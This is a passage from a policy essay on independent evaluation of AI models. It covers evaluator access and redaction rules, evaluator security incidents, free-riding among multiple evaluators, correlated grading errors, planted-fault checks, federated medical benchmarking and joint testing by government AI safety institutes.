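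This statement is a useful safeguard, because the investigators could have changed it if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. But readers have to trust the investigators' view of what was important, and no outsider could overrule OpenAI. The investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and suggested legally compelling companies to cooperate after severe incidents. The NTSB, which investigates US air crashes, can subpoena records. It lets manufacturers help establish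 the facts but keeps them out of its analysis.

The investigators were more positive. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent for independent investigations. But the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, and METR had publicly asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For even more thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

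Both views are reasonable. The investigators did their own analysis, and their published doubts about the data make their answers to the seven questions more believable. But OpenAI chose the boundaries of the investigation and controlled the release of non-public facts. The public therefore cannot learn from the report whether the company's safeguards were adequate or whether it handled the incident well, which are the questions on which OpenAI most needs outside accountability.

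### What auditors may demand by law

A legal right of access makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer's goodwill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, creates such a right for annual audits. The July text of the FRONTIER bill in the US House of Representatives would create two, one for its annual audits and one for its IVO assessments:

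| Question | Illinois annual audit | FRONTIER annual audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the auditor demand? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Timely access to necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, in unredacted form |
| What limits may the developer set? | Security rules, including bans on taking notes or making copies | The same | Reasonable rules, narrowly designed to protect business secrets |
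| Which officials can read the unredacted report? | None has a clear right to | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary automatically; the Attorney General on request |
| Who settles disputes about redactions? | No set procedure | No set procedure | The Under Secretary, within 30 days |
| What if the developer refuses access? | No specific penalty, though a court might find that the required audit never took place | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

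The Illinois right covers "materials", so a developer could argue that it does not extend to staff interviews or tests of the model. The audit is also limited to compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and published reports. In the running case, an auditor could reasonably demand the internal results behind a published summary, but would find it harder to demand the weights.

Officials in Illinois may also know less than the auditor. The developer keeps the full report, publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, and sends that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access, they still get the redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the law gives officials no clear way to do so. The Attorney General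 could sue over an excessive redaction, but would first have to suspect what it hid.

The FRONTIER bill handles this better. An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the regulator's copy. A developer that redacted the public version of an annual audit would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted one. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access, which would give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

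Under the bill, the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could request a review of a redaction in an IVO's report, but the IVO itself could not. It should have that right, since it knows best what the public version leaves out. The bill would also allow redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The extra filter in the running case might qualify, so the developer could try to hide the fact that undermines its claim. Keeping secret how a filter works can be justified, but the public version should always state whether customers have it.

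Bans on notes and copies also weaken the evaluator's accountability. The PCAOB inspects financial audits to check whether the auditor's work supported its conclusion. An inspector cannot later do the same for A if A leaves the building with nothing in writing. If a developer has good reason to keep the papers on site, it should have to store a sealed set that A can add to, the regulator can open, and the developer cannot alter.

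### The cost of more people holding secrets

Developers have a legitimate security reason to limit access. Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a detailed report on a weakness could help attackers exploit it. Each additional evaluator gives attackers another organization to break into. If each evaluator had an independent 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among five evaluators would be nearly 10 percent (1 − 0.98^5). The 2 percent is an illustration, since nobody has good data on the true figure.

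METR's record shows that evaluators can make basic security mistakes. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR API key, a code that lets software use a model. Over three weeks they used credits that would have cost about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In a separate attack in May, intruders probed METR's public infrastructure. METR disclosed both attacks on 31 August and said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information.

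The key leaked from a researcher's personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but an app on it, written largely by AI, let people in when a security check failed. According to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*, nobody noticed for so long partly because METR wasn't paying for the credits and so had no spending limit to set off an alarm. Its staff were also used to strange error messages, because they often ran large tests and worked with early versions of models.

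ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the key worked only for METR's account for public models, which limited the damage. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. Evaluators should therefore keep separate accounts for public and unreleased models, and developers should put a spending limit and an expiry date on every key, including free ones.

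Hurel and colleagues describe seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including model theft, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They match these risks to types of access and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator, or both. Their main principles are to give people only the access they need, only for as long as they need it, and to plan as if someone will eventually break in.

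Google, whose models evaluators want to examine, supported the project. That does not make the advice wrong, and the taskforce also argues that poor access is holding back good evaluation. But its severity ratings are indicative, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts rather than on measured rates of harm. A developer should not be able to refuse a request just by citing a high rating. It should have to show that the requested access is riskier than the alternatives and offer a safer way to answer the same question.

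Secrets may not be safe with the developer either, as the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure shows. It makes sense to weigh the extra risk from each added evaluator against the chance that it finds something the others would miss. On that basis, many evaluators can do black-box testing, because it reveals little, but only a few should work with the weights.

### Clean rooms, on-site work and divided information

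Companies considering a merger often need to examine each other's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. They use a *clean room*, an isolated physical or digital space where people can analyze confidential information without taking it away. The people who work there, called a *clean team*, stay out of decisions that the information could improperly influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest both for AI audits. For example, an evaluator that examines two competing developers could use a separate team for each, so that neither company's plans reach the other.

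Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices or on laptops that the developer monitors. This protects secrets with little new technology, but the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn which requests the evaluators use. It could then train the next model to refuse those requests and few others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure testing environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. The regulator or a neutral company could run these environments, and secure enclaves might eventually let evaluators test weights without seeing them.

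A less obvious drawback of on-site work is that evaluators lose access to the evidence when they leave. METR's investigators wrote some of their report after their on-site work at OpenAI had ended, and in a few places they admit that they could no longer check a quotation or find out how an event had ended. Evaluators should be able to return and recheck the evidence until they have signed the final report.

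Another way to protect secrets is to divide them among evaluators. B might examine the weights, C the training records and D the minutes of release decisions, so that a thief who broke into one organization would get only some of the secrets. But each evaluator would also see only some of them, which brings back the problem of many hands. If B sees only the settings of the test version and C only those of the customers' version, neither will notice the extra filter.

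The solution is to split up the dangerous details but let one party see how everything fits together. As lead auditor, A needs a complete list of the versions in use, with the filters and tools attached to each, and the right to send a specialist to investigate any difference. A doesn't need to hold the weights or know exactly how each filter works. The list would be of little use to a thief, and it would have exposed the problem in the running case.

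### Terms for an access agreement

Where the law gives no right of access, the contract has to provide it. The evaluator should settle these terms before work starts, since its bargaining position will be weaker once it has found something embarrassing:

- Scope: The contract lists the models, dates and questions, and lets the evaluator follow evidence beyond them. If the developer objects, a regulator or an agreed outsider decides.
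- Timing: Access begins early enough for the findings to affect the decision they concern, such as a model's release, and lasts until the evaluator signs its final report.
- Rate limits: The developer allows enough requests to test the claim, plus enough computing power to analyze the results, and raises the limits promptly if they prove too low.
- Completeness: The developer explains how it selected each set of records, and the evaluator can trace a random sample to see what is missing.
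- Security: The evaluator uses separate, expiring keys with spending limits, reports any breach quickly, and returns or seals confidential material at the end.
- Right to publish: The developer has a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, to correct factual errors. It cannot change the conclusions or delay publication beyond that period, even if it ends the contract.
- Redaction rule: The developer can redact only on listed grounds and must mark each redaction and give a reason. The regulator receives the full report, and someone independent of the developer settles disputes within 30 days.
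- Duty to report refusals: The evaluator lists every request that the developer refused, narrowed or delayed, with the reason given, and says which conclusions it therefore cannot draw. If the developer would not show A the customers' settings, for example, A's report would have to state that its result covers only the test version.

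## Dividing the work without free-riding

Good access helps only if someone uses it. Suppose the contract in the running case lets all five evaluators compare the test version of the model with the version customers use. Each knows that the other four can do this too, so each may leave it to them. If all five do, the extra filter goes unnoticed again.

Evaluators can duplicate work or split it. If five evaluators each send the same 3,000 requests, they can catch one another's mistakes, but they need 15,000 requests in total and each is tempted to rely on the others. If each sends a different 600, they need only 3,000 in total, and everyone knows who is responsible for which share. But then nobody repeats a careless evaluator's share, and some tasks may not be assigned to anyone.

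### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's effort is enough to provide something the whole group wants, but everyone would prefer that somebody else made the effort.

Suppose an evaluator must spend *c* to make the comparison, and every evaluator gains a larger amount, *b*, if any of them catches the fault, because a correct joint report protects all their reputations. An evaluator working alone would always make the comparison. Now suppose *n* evaluators decide separately, and each skips the comparison with probability *q*. An evaluator that makes the comparison gets *b* − *c*. One that skips it gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 also skip it, so its expected gain is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).

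If checking paid better, everyone would check more often, and if skipping paid better, everyone would skip more often. The behavior is therefore stable only when the two are equal, which means that *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* skip is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If the comparison costs $20,000 and catching the fault is worth $100,000 to each evaluator, *c*/*b* is 0.2:

| Number of evaluators | Chance that a given evaluator skips | Chance that nobody checks |
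|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

With two or more evaluators, the average number who check stays at about 1.6 or 1.7. But the chance that none of them checks is much higher with ten evaluators than with two.

This result assumes that the evaluators have the same costs and benefits, cannot see what the others do, and care only about their own payoff. It also assumes that one check always finds the fault, and that nobody gets extra credit for finding it or blame for failing to look. If those who check can share the cost, a larger group may even be more likely to catch the fault.

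The calculation also assumes that the evaluators know there is a fault to find. If they think only half of all models have one, checking is worth $50,000 on average instead of $100,000, and the chance that all five skip the check rises to 32 percent. If they think fewer than one model in five has a fault, checking costs more than it is worth, so none of them has a reason to do it.

In another, much better stable outcome, everyone expects evaluator C to make the comparison, so the other four skip it and C does the work because nobody else will. The evaluators only need a way to settle on C. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) found that, in experiments with unequal players, theories in which people settle on an obvious volunteer predicted behavior better than the random skipping described above. Responsibility still became diluted in some groups, so a scheme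 should name the volunteer rather than rely on one emerging.

The same problem affects readers who might check a published result. *The Inspection Game in Science* (Verbeck, 2018) models a researcher who may publish faulty work and readers who may check it. Having more interested readers can leave more errors undetected, because each reader relies on the others to check. A researcher might also exaggerate a result to attract a larger and less careful audience. This possibility is theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt that a public evaluation record is reliable just because many people could inspect it.

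### The verifier's dilemma in open networks

Computers called miners maintain the transaction record of Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency, in place of a central bookkeeper. They compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, and the winner earns a reward. Miners are also supposed to check each other's blocks, but the reward goes to whoever adds a block first, so a miner that stops to check falls behind those that don't. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks without checking them.

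In July 2015, invalid versions of the Bitcoin record persisted because a large share of miners had stopped fully checking new blocks before building on them, according to Wilcox (2015) in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*. Garzik (2015) pointed out in reply that miners with invalid blocks had lost income. The network therefore punished careless miners, but the risk of losing a reward had not been enough to make them check beforehand.

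If an open evaluation network pays everyone who confirms a test result, a participant can copy the first result and collect the same fee as someone who repeated the test. Requiring participants to submit their results before they see each other's would prevent copying. They could still guess, though, and "no harmful reply" is nearly always the right guess for a model that rarely gives one.

### Evidence from joint audits

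In a joint audit, two or more independent firms examine one company's accounts and sign a single report. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this from a double audit, in which each firm does all the work, and a dual audit, in which each examines different information and gives its own opinion. Joint auditors split the work, review each other's share and are jointly liable for the result, so their experience is useful for AI evaluation, although the task is different.

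*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model of free-riding between joint auditors. In the model, big firms can gather precise evidence at lower cost than small ones, and they bear more of the loss if the accounts are wrong. Two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm would alone, but a big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than that. Deng and colleagues note that the European Commission had promoted pairing big firms with small ones to help the smaller firms grow.

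The audit firm Forvis Mazars has compiled research on joint audits, including a 2021 model by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani. In that model, free-riding is most likely when the two auditors have unequal expertise. Giving more of the work to the better auditor can then improve the audit, but an uneven split can do harm when both are equally skilled.

Studies of real audits disagree. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues reviewed the main ones available in 2013:

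| Comparison | Companies and years | Audit quality | Audit fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish companies before and after the duty to have two auditors ended | 117 listed companies, 2003–2007 | No difference found | Fell in the first year after a switch to one auditor |
| France, where joint audits are compulsory, with Germany | 386 listed companies in each country, 2005–2010 | No difference found | Higher in France |
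| France with Italy and the UK | 177 French, 102 Italian and 210 British companies, 2007–2009 | Not studied | Higher in France |
| Swedish companies that chose joint audits with those that did not | 1,257 yearly observations of listed companies, plus samples of private ones, 2001–2007 | Better with joint audits | Higher with joint audits |
| Companies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden with and without voluntary joint audits | 715 listed companies, 2007 | Not studied | Lower with joint audits |

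The favorable Swedish result may partly reflect which companies chose a second auditor. The researchers matched companies with similar characteristics, but a company that volunteers for more scrutiny may already keep better accounts. France requires every company of the relevant type to have two auditors, so researchers have to compare French companies with those in other countries, where laws and audit rules differ in many ways.

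Denmark offers a cleaner comparison because it stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. A later study, *From joint to single audits* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2018), again found no difference in abnormal accruals, a possible sign of manipulated profits. Most of the Danish finance chiefs it surveyed also saw no difference in quality. But many of the earlier audits were joint only in name. The law didn't specify how to divide the work, and one firm often billed more than 80 percent of the fees. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what two active auditors can achieve.

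The findings on fees are just as unsettled. *Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that fees fell only where one auditor had dominated the joint audit. But in their earlier working paper, as Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe it, the saving came mainly from companies where both auditors had played a significant part. *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?* (Velte, 2017) found only 21 suitable published studies in the whole field.

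France tried harder than Denmark to make both auditors share the work. Its professional standards require a balanced division, but in 2011 its financial markets regulator still found very uneven fees between the two auditors. A 1993 report had also found that both auditors belonged to the same network at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies, and the profession then banned the practice. An AI regulator should likewise check who owns and funds each evaluator before treating two evaluations as independent.

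A second auditor can still expose a problem that the first does not report. In the early 2000s, the French media company Vivendi Universal had two auditors, Arthur Andersen and the smaller firm Salustro Reydel. Andersen stayed silent about the accounting treatment of a stake in the broadcaster BSkyB, while Salustro Reydel exposed the irregularity with the support of the financial markets regulator. The smaller auditor is therefore not always the free-rider, though one case cannot show that joint audits usually work. The regulator's support probably mattered, since Salustro Reydel was contradicting both its client and a much larger firm.

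Joint liability may not always encourage auditors to challenge a company, because the volunteer's dilemma can arise even between two firms. Lobo et al. (2013) studied French companies' disclosures about assets that had lost value and found that pairs of the largest audit firms did not improve them. They suggest that each firm has little reason to press the company for more when the other will share any damage to their reputations.

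On balance, the evidence favors rules about which evaluator does what. It doesn't support assuming that a second evaluator will raise quality. Sweden's financial regulator can appoint a second auditor for a bank, which at least keeps the bank from choosing a passive one. An AI regulator could appoint one of the five evaluators in the same way.

### Why independent evaluators miss the same fault

Even if all five evaluators work hard, they may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 30 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent. But suppose none of them can detect 10 percent of faults, perhaps because they all use the same test questions. Each evaluator still misses 30 percent in total, but about 10 percent of faults now go undetected by all five, roughly 40 times as many as when their misses were independent.

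Extra evaluators soon add little in this situation. A second one reduces the share of faults that go undetected from 30 percent to about 14 percent, and a third reduces it to about 11 percent. Even a hundred more could not bring it below 10 percent.

Software engineers have tested whether independent work leads to independent mistakes. Some safety systems run several programs that different teams wrote for the same task, and act on the majority result. This works well if the programs rarely fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities work separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defense problem.

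Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures could explain, and in two of those cases eight failed together. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers went wrong on the same ones. Defenders of the method replied that stricter development rules would have prevented many of the shared faults. Even so, the experiment shows that people's mistakes are not independent just because they work separately.

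AI evaluators face a newer version of the problem because they often use language models to grade replies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

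Similarity between models can also bias the grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave better scores to models similar to themselves. Newer models may differ from the ones in these studies, but an evaluator should measure the overlap rather than assume it has gone away. In the running case, five grading models from five companies could all overlook the same kind of dangerous advice about a power grid. The evaluators' five clean results would then be much weaker evidence than they appear.

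### Assigned coverage and planned overlap

The easiest remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to give every task a named owner. Before work begins, the lead auditor can list the tasks, write one evaluator's name beside each, and check that no task is left without a name. If C is assigned to compare the test version with the customers' version, C can't assume that D is doing it.

A designer also has to decide how to divide the 3,000 requests. If each evaluator took a different topic, its specialists could judge the replies better, but an unusual result from one evaluator might reflect either its topic or its carelessness. Dividing the requests at random makes the five shares comparable. If four evaluators find no helpful replies and the fifth finds six, the lead auditor can infer that the evaluators probably graded differently, because chance would rarely produce such a gap. If a topic needs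 a specialist, the evaluators can still draw requests at random and send the replies on that topic to the specialist for grading.

Some overlap is worth the extra work. Each evaluator could receive 60 requests that another evaluator also has, without either knowing which ones they share. This would add only 300 requests to the total and let the lead auditor compare their grades.

Overlap can also help estimate how many problems both evaluators missed. Suppose B and C grade the same large set of replies. B finds 12 harmful ones, C finds 10, and 6 of them appear on both lists. C found half of B's 12, which suggests that C finds about half of all harmful replies. Since C found 10, the total is probably about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain unfound. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low if B and C tend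 to miss the same replies, so the lead auditor should treat it as a minimum.

Assigned work can also protect small specialists. *Joint audit, audit market structure, and consumer surplus* estimates that small audit firms would gain market share from compulsory joint audits only if the two auditors did not have to share the work equally. A small AI evaluator that excels at one kind of test should therefore be assigned that test and paid for it, without having to take on an equal share of all the testing.

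### Random re-runs

Naming an owner doesn't guarantee that the owner does the work. Suppose D invented 30 percent of its 600 results. If the regulator repeats 20 randomly chosen tests, and repeating a test always exposes an invented result, the chance of missing the fraud is 0.7^20, or about 0.08 percent. The regulator must choose the 20 only after D has filed all its results, because otherwise D will do those 20 properly.

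Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If D invented only 5 percent of its results, 20 re-runs would have a 36 percent chance of missing all of them, and the regulator would need 59 re-runs to reduce that chance to 5 percent. But an evaluator that invents only a few results saves little work, so it has less to gain.

Repeating a test does not always expose an invented result. The Gujarat back-checks measured pollution, where a made-up number would often differ from a fresh reading. In the running case, the model refuses nearly every request. Even if it helps with 1 in 200, a re-run would match an invented refusal 99.5 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore require the full text of each reply and ask the developer whether its systems received each request at the stated time. It should also re-grade a sample of real replies, since an evaluator can send every request without reading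 the answers.

Section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the US House of Representatives, would help by letting the regulator, the Under Secretary, order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The order could go to the developer or to a licensed IVO. However, the section does not require a different IVO to do the work, so the original IVO might confirm its own findings. It also sets no minimum number of re-runs, so a busy regulator might use the power only after an accident, and evaluators would learn to expect no check before then. A better rule would send a random share of every assessment to an IVO that took no part in it.

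### Planted faults

In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) describe TrueBit, a system for getting strangers to do large computations correctly. They considered paying people to check each other's answers, but a lazy checker can take the money and approve everything. Paying checkers only for the errors they find gives them little reason to look when errors are rare.

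TrueBit pays for errors and makes sure that some exist. It occasionally orders the person doing a computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays that person for it. Checkers don't know when this will happen, so they always have a reason to look. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, planted faults raise the chance that a search will find an error. They also provide evidence about who is searching, which real faults can do only if someone eventually finds them.

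Whole models with a planted fault are expensive to prepare, so for routine use an AI regulator could mix known harmful replies into the ones that evaluators grade. Suppose it hides 20 among the 600 replies D grades and expects D to find at least 16. A careful grader that recognizes 95 percent of them would pass 99.7 percent of the time, while one that skims and recognizes only half would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. Requiring all 20 would be a mistake, because the careful grader would fail nearly two times in three.

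Planted replies must be as hard to recognize as real ones, or they will show only that D can spot obvious examples. The regulator must also remove them before anyone calculates the model's true rate. Planted replies cannot reveal a kind of danger that nobody has thought of, because the regulator can only plant what it already knows about.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of TrueBit, because people may look for ways to claim the prize without doing the checks. They also worry that someone who makes a genuine error might pretend the system ordered it. A developer caught with an extra filter could likewise claim that the regulator had planted it. The regulator should therefore lodge a sealed list of planted faults with a court or another outside body before each evaluation. After the evaluators file their results,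 anyone allowed to see the list can tell which faults were real.

### Pay for unique findings

In the volunteer's dilemma, an evaluator that does nothing benefits as much as the one that finds the fault, but a prize can change this. Suppose evaluators gain nothing from someone else's discovery, and those who report the fault split $100,000 equally. If the check still costs $20,000, each of five evaluators would cover its costs even if all five checked. With ten evaluators, each would check about half the time, and the chance that nobody checked would fall from 17 percent to about 0.1 percent.

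Prizes may lead evaluators to report weak evidence as a discovery. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) addresses this problem by combining rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms, which suits a computation with one right answer. In AI evaluation, a heavy penalty could discourage an honest warning about an uncertain danger, so the regulator should penalize only alarms that the evaluator had no reasonable basis for.

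Prizes also reward evaluators for keeping promising leads from each other until their reports are ready, and they pay nothing for carefully establishing that a model is safe, although a regulator needs that result just as much. Most of an evaluator's income should therefore come from a fixed fee for assigned work, with a smaller bonus for each confirmed fault that no other evaluator reported. The money should come from the regulator or a pooled fund, because a developer that pays evaluators to find faults in its own model has a reason to dispute every finding.

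### Deliberately different methods

These incentives cannot help an evaluator find a fault that its method cannot detect. The lead auditor should choose evaluators partly for how differently they work, so that they are less likely to miss the same faults. The number of separate companies matters less, because five firms that use the same questions and grading model may provide little more information than one.

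The evaluators in the running case still need a common core so that their 3,000 results form a meaningful total, but the rest of their work can differ. B can try to extract harmful advice through long conversations in which each question looks innocent, while C compares versions of the model through customer accounts. D can have human experts grade replies that a language model has already passed. E can ignore the model's replies and search the developer's records for worse results that the developer's own staff obtained.

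The lead auditor can test whether the evaluators really miss different faults. Before the evaluation, it could give all five the same set of known faults and record which ones each evaluator misses. If B and D miss the same ones, replacing D with a weaker evaluator that catches those faults may improve the group. For example, an evaluator that finds only half of all faults but catches every one the others miss helps this evaluation more than a second copy of the best evaluator.

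## Running tests in many places and combining the results

The five evaluators may work differently, but their results on the 3,000 shared requests still have to be combined into one finding. Someone must collect the results, decide whether they are similar enough to combine, and decide what to do if they conflict. Medicine has useful experience with this, because hospitals hold the best data for testing medical AI and often cannot share it.

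### How MedPerf takes the model to the data

Federated evaluation gets around this restriction by moving the model instead of the patient records. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform that does this in six steps:

1. A benchmark committee defines a medical task and supplies software to prepare the data and score the answers, along with a sample model. The committee may include regulators, clinicians and patients' representatives.
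2. Each hospital runs the preparation software on its own records, labels them with the correct answers, and registers a description of the dataset on a central server.
3. Each model's owner packs the model into a *container*, a bundle of software designed to run the same way on different computers. The committee approves the models and datasets that will take part.
4. The hospital downloads a model, checks that it is the registered one, and runs it on its own computers.
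5. The scoring software compares the model's answers with the hospital's labels.
6. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The committee sets the rules for releasing the combined results.

The server holds no patient records, but it records who ran which steps, so the committee knows whom to ask about an odd result. However, the last step lets each hospital withhold its scores, and the committee may also let a model's owner decide whether to share them. A hospital with carelessly labeled data or a developer with a poor model could therefore withhold scores and have this mistaken for a technical failure. The committee should publish the number of missing results and require a reason for each. It should also exclude the models' owners from its membership, which MedPerf does not require.

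### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

MedPerf's main trial was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition between models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, with 2,625 test cases. The organizers first ran each container in an isolated environment, partly to protect the hospitals from malicious code. They also had to convert the containers to another format because some hospitals' IT departments did not allow the original.

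The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Human experts who outline the same tumors score about 0.83 against each other. The top-ranked model had a median above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at several and failed badly on some patients, including some at institutions that had supplied training data.

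The best models performed about equally well at any one institution, but the same model's scores varied much more between institutions. A test at a single hospital could have ranked the models reasonably well and still misled another hospital about how well the top-ranked model would work there.

The organizers ranked the models within each institution and then gave every institution equal weight. Giving every patient equal weight instead can change the result. Suppose a model succeeds with 95 percent of 900 patients at a large hospital and 50 percent of 100 patients at a small one. It succeeds with 90.5 percent of patients overall, but the average of the two hospitals' rates is 72.5 percent. Both figures are correct, so the committee should choose one before it sees any results, and publish each institution's rate as well.

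Most of the practical trouble came from differences between computers. Setting up the software took several weeks, and organizers solved problems by email and video call. Five institutions ran only some of the models, in part because their graphics processors could not run the converted containers. Running the models was easier. All 41 took 86 hours to process 100 patients on one processor.

The labels used for scoring were also unreliable. After the competition, 16 institutions shared labels for 1,201 patients with the organizers, who found major errors in 125 cases, or 10.4 percent. Some outlines were empty, and others marked blood as tumor. Removing these cases did not change the results significantly. But the organizers could not inspect the labels for more than half of the test cases, because those labels never left the hospitals.

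The labels may also have favored some of the competing models. Many labels began as outlines that earlier models drew and specialists then corrected. One of the tools that drew them, nnU-Net, was also the basis of the winning model. If a specialist missed a mistake in an outline, a competing model with the same weakness would have scored well for repeating it.

### What hospitals can teach evaluators of general-purpose models

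FeTS makes a good case for testing a general-purpose model in many places. A bank, a school and a hospital may see failures that a central laboratory would not think to look for. The challenge also suggests that a scheme should budget more for technical support and for checking the answer key than for computing time.

The comparison with FeTS is limited in several ways. Specialists can roughly agree on a tumor's boundary, but two experts may disagree about whether a paragraph would help someone attack a power grid. FeTS measured ordinary performance, and even 2,625 cases would be too few to establish that a harmful failure happens less than once in 1,000 requests. The hospitals also had little reason to deceive anyone, so the trial didn't test how the system would cope with dishonest sites.

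Developers are also unlikely to send the weights of their best models to dozens of sites. Karargyris and colleagues say MedPerf can test a model that stays on its developer's servers, using the container only to pass questions to it. But this sends the hospital's data to the developer, and the hospital cannot check the model file, so it needs other proof of which model answered.

### Joint tests by government institutes

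Government institutes have tried testing general-purpose models jointly. Their international network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its early exercises were meant to improve testing methods rather than judge particular models.

In its first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had the American, British and Singaporean institutes test the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 percent and the US 96.4 percent. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model was allowed to write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

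The gap was wider on a reading test, where the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. This reflected a difference in method rather than an error, as the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. The British score better indicates what a casual user would get and the American one what the model can do with good instructions, so an average would measure neither.

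Reconciling scores in this way puts pressure on the evaluator whose score differs, while those who agree may not check their own work. Every joint evaluation should publish original scores next to corrected ones, as the network did for Singapore, so that readers can question any changes.

The next exercise divided the work by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran all of the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated those in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. A language model graded the replies, and then people at the participating institutes graded them again. The grades differed for 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. They differed most often when the tested model opened with a warning but then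 gave harmful help, and the grading model accepted the reply because of the warning.

Local reviewers also noticed when a question did not suit their country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. Such local knowledge is a strong reason to involve many countries, but the example also shows that the same prompt may not test the same thing everywhere.

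The institutes learned to agree on more in advance. For the cybersecurity part of this exercise, they settled their prompts before testing, which shortened the review afterward, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office began the cybersecurity part with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, had a much larger effect on one of the two models. On one set of tasks, that model's average score fell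 by about 39 percent as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15.

Two accounts of this result differ on which model showed the decline. Seah and colleagues attribute it to "Model E", and their data support this. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes it to "Model F". A reader who knew only the summary would avoid high temperatures for the wrong model. When many institutions contribute to a report, one named person should check the summary against the data.

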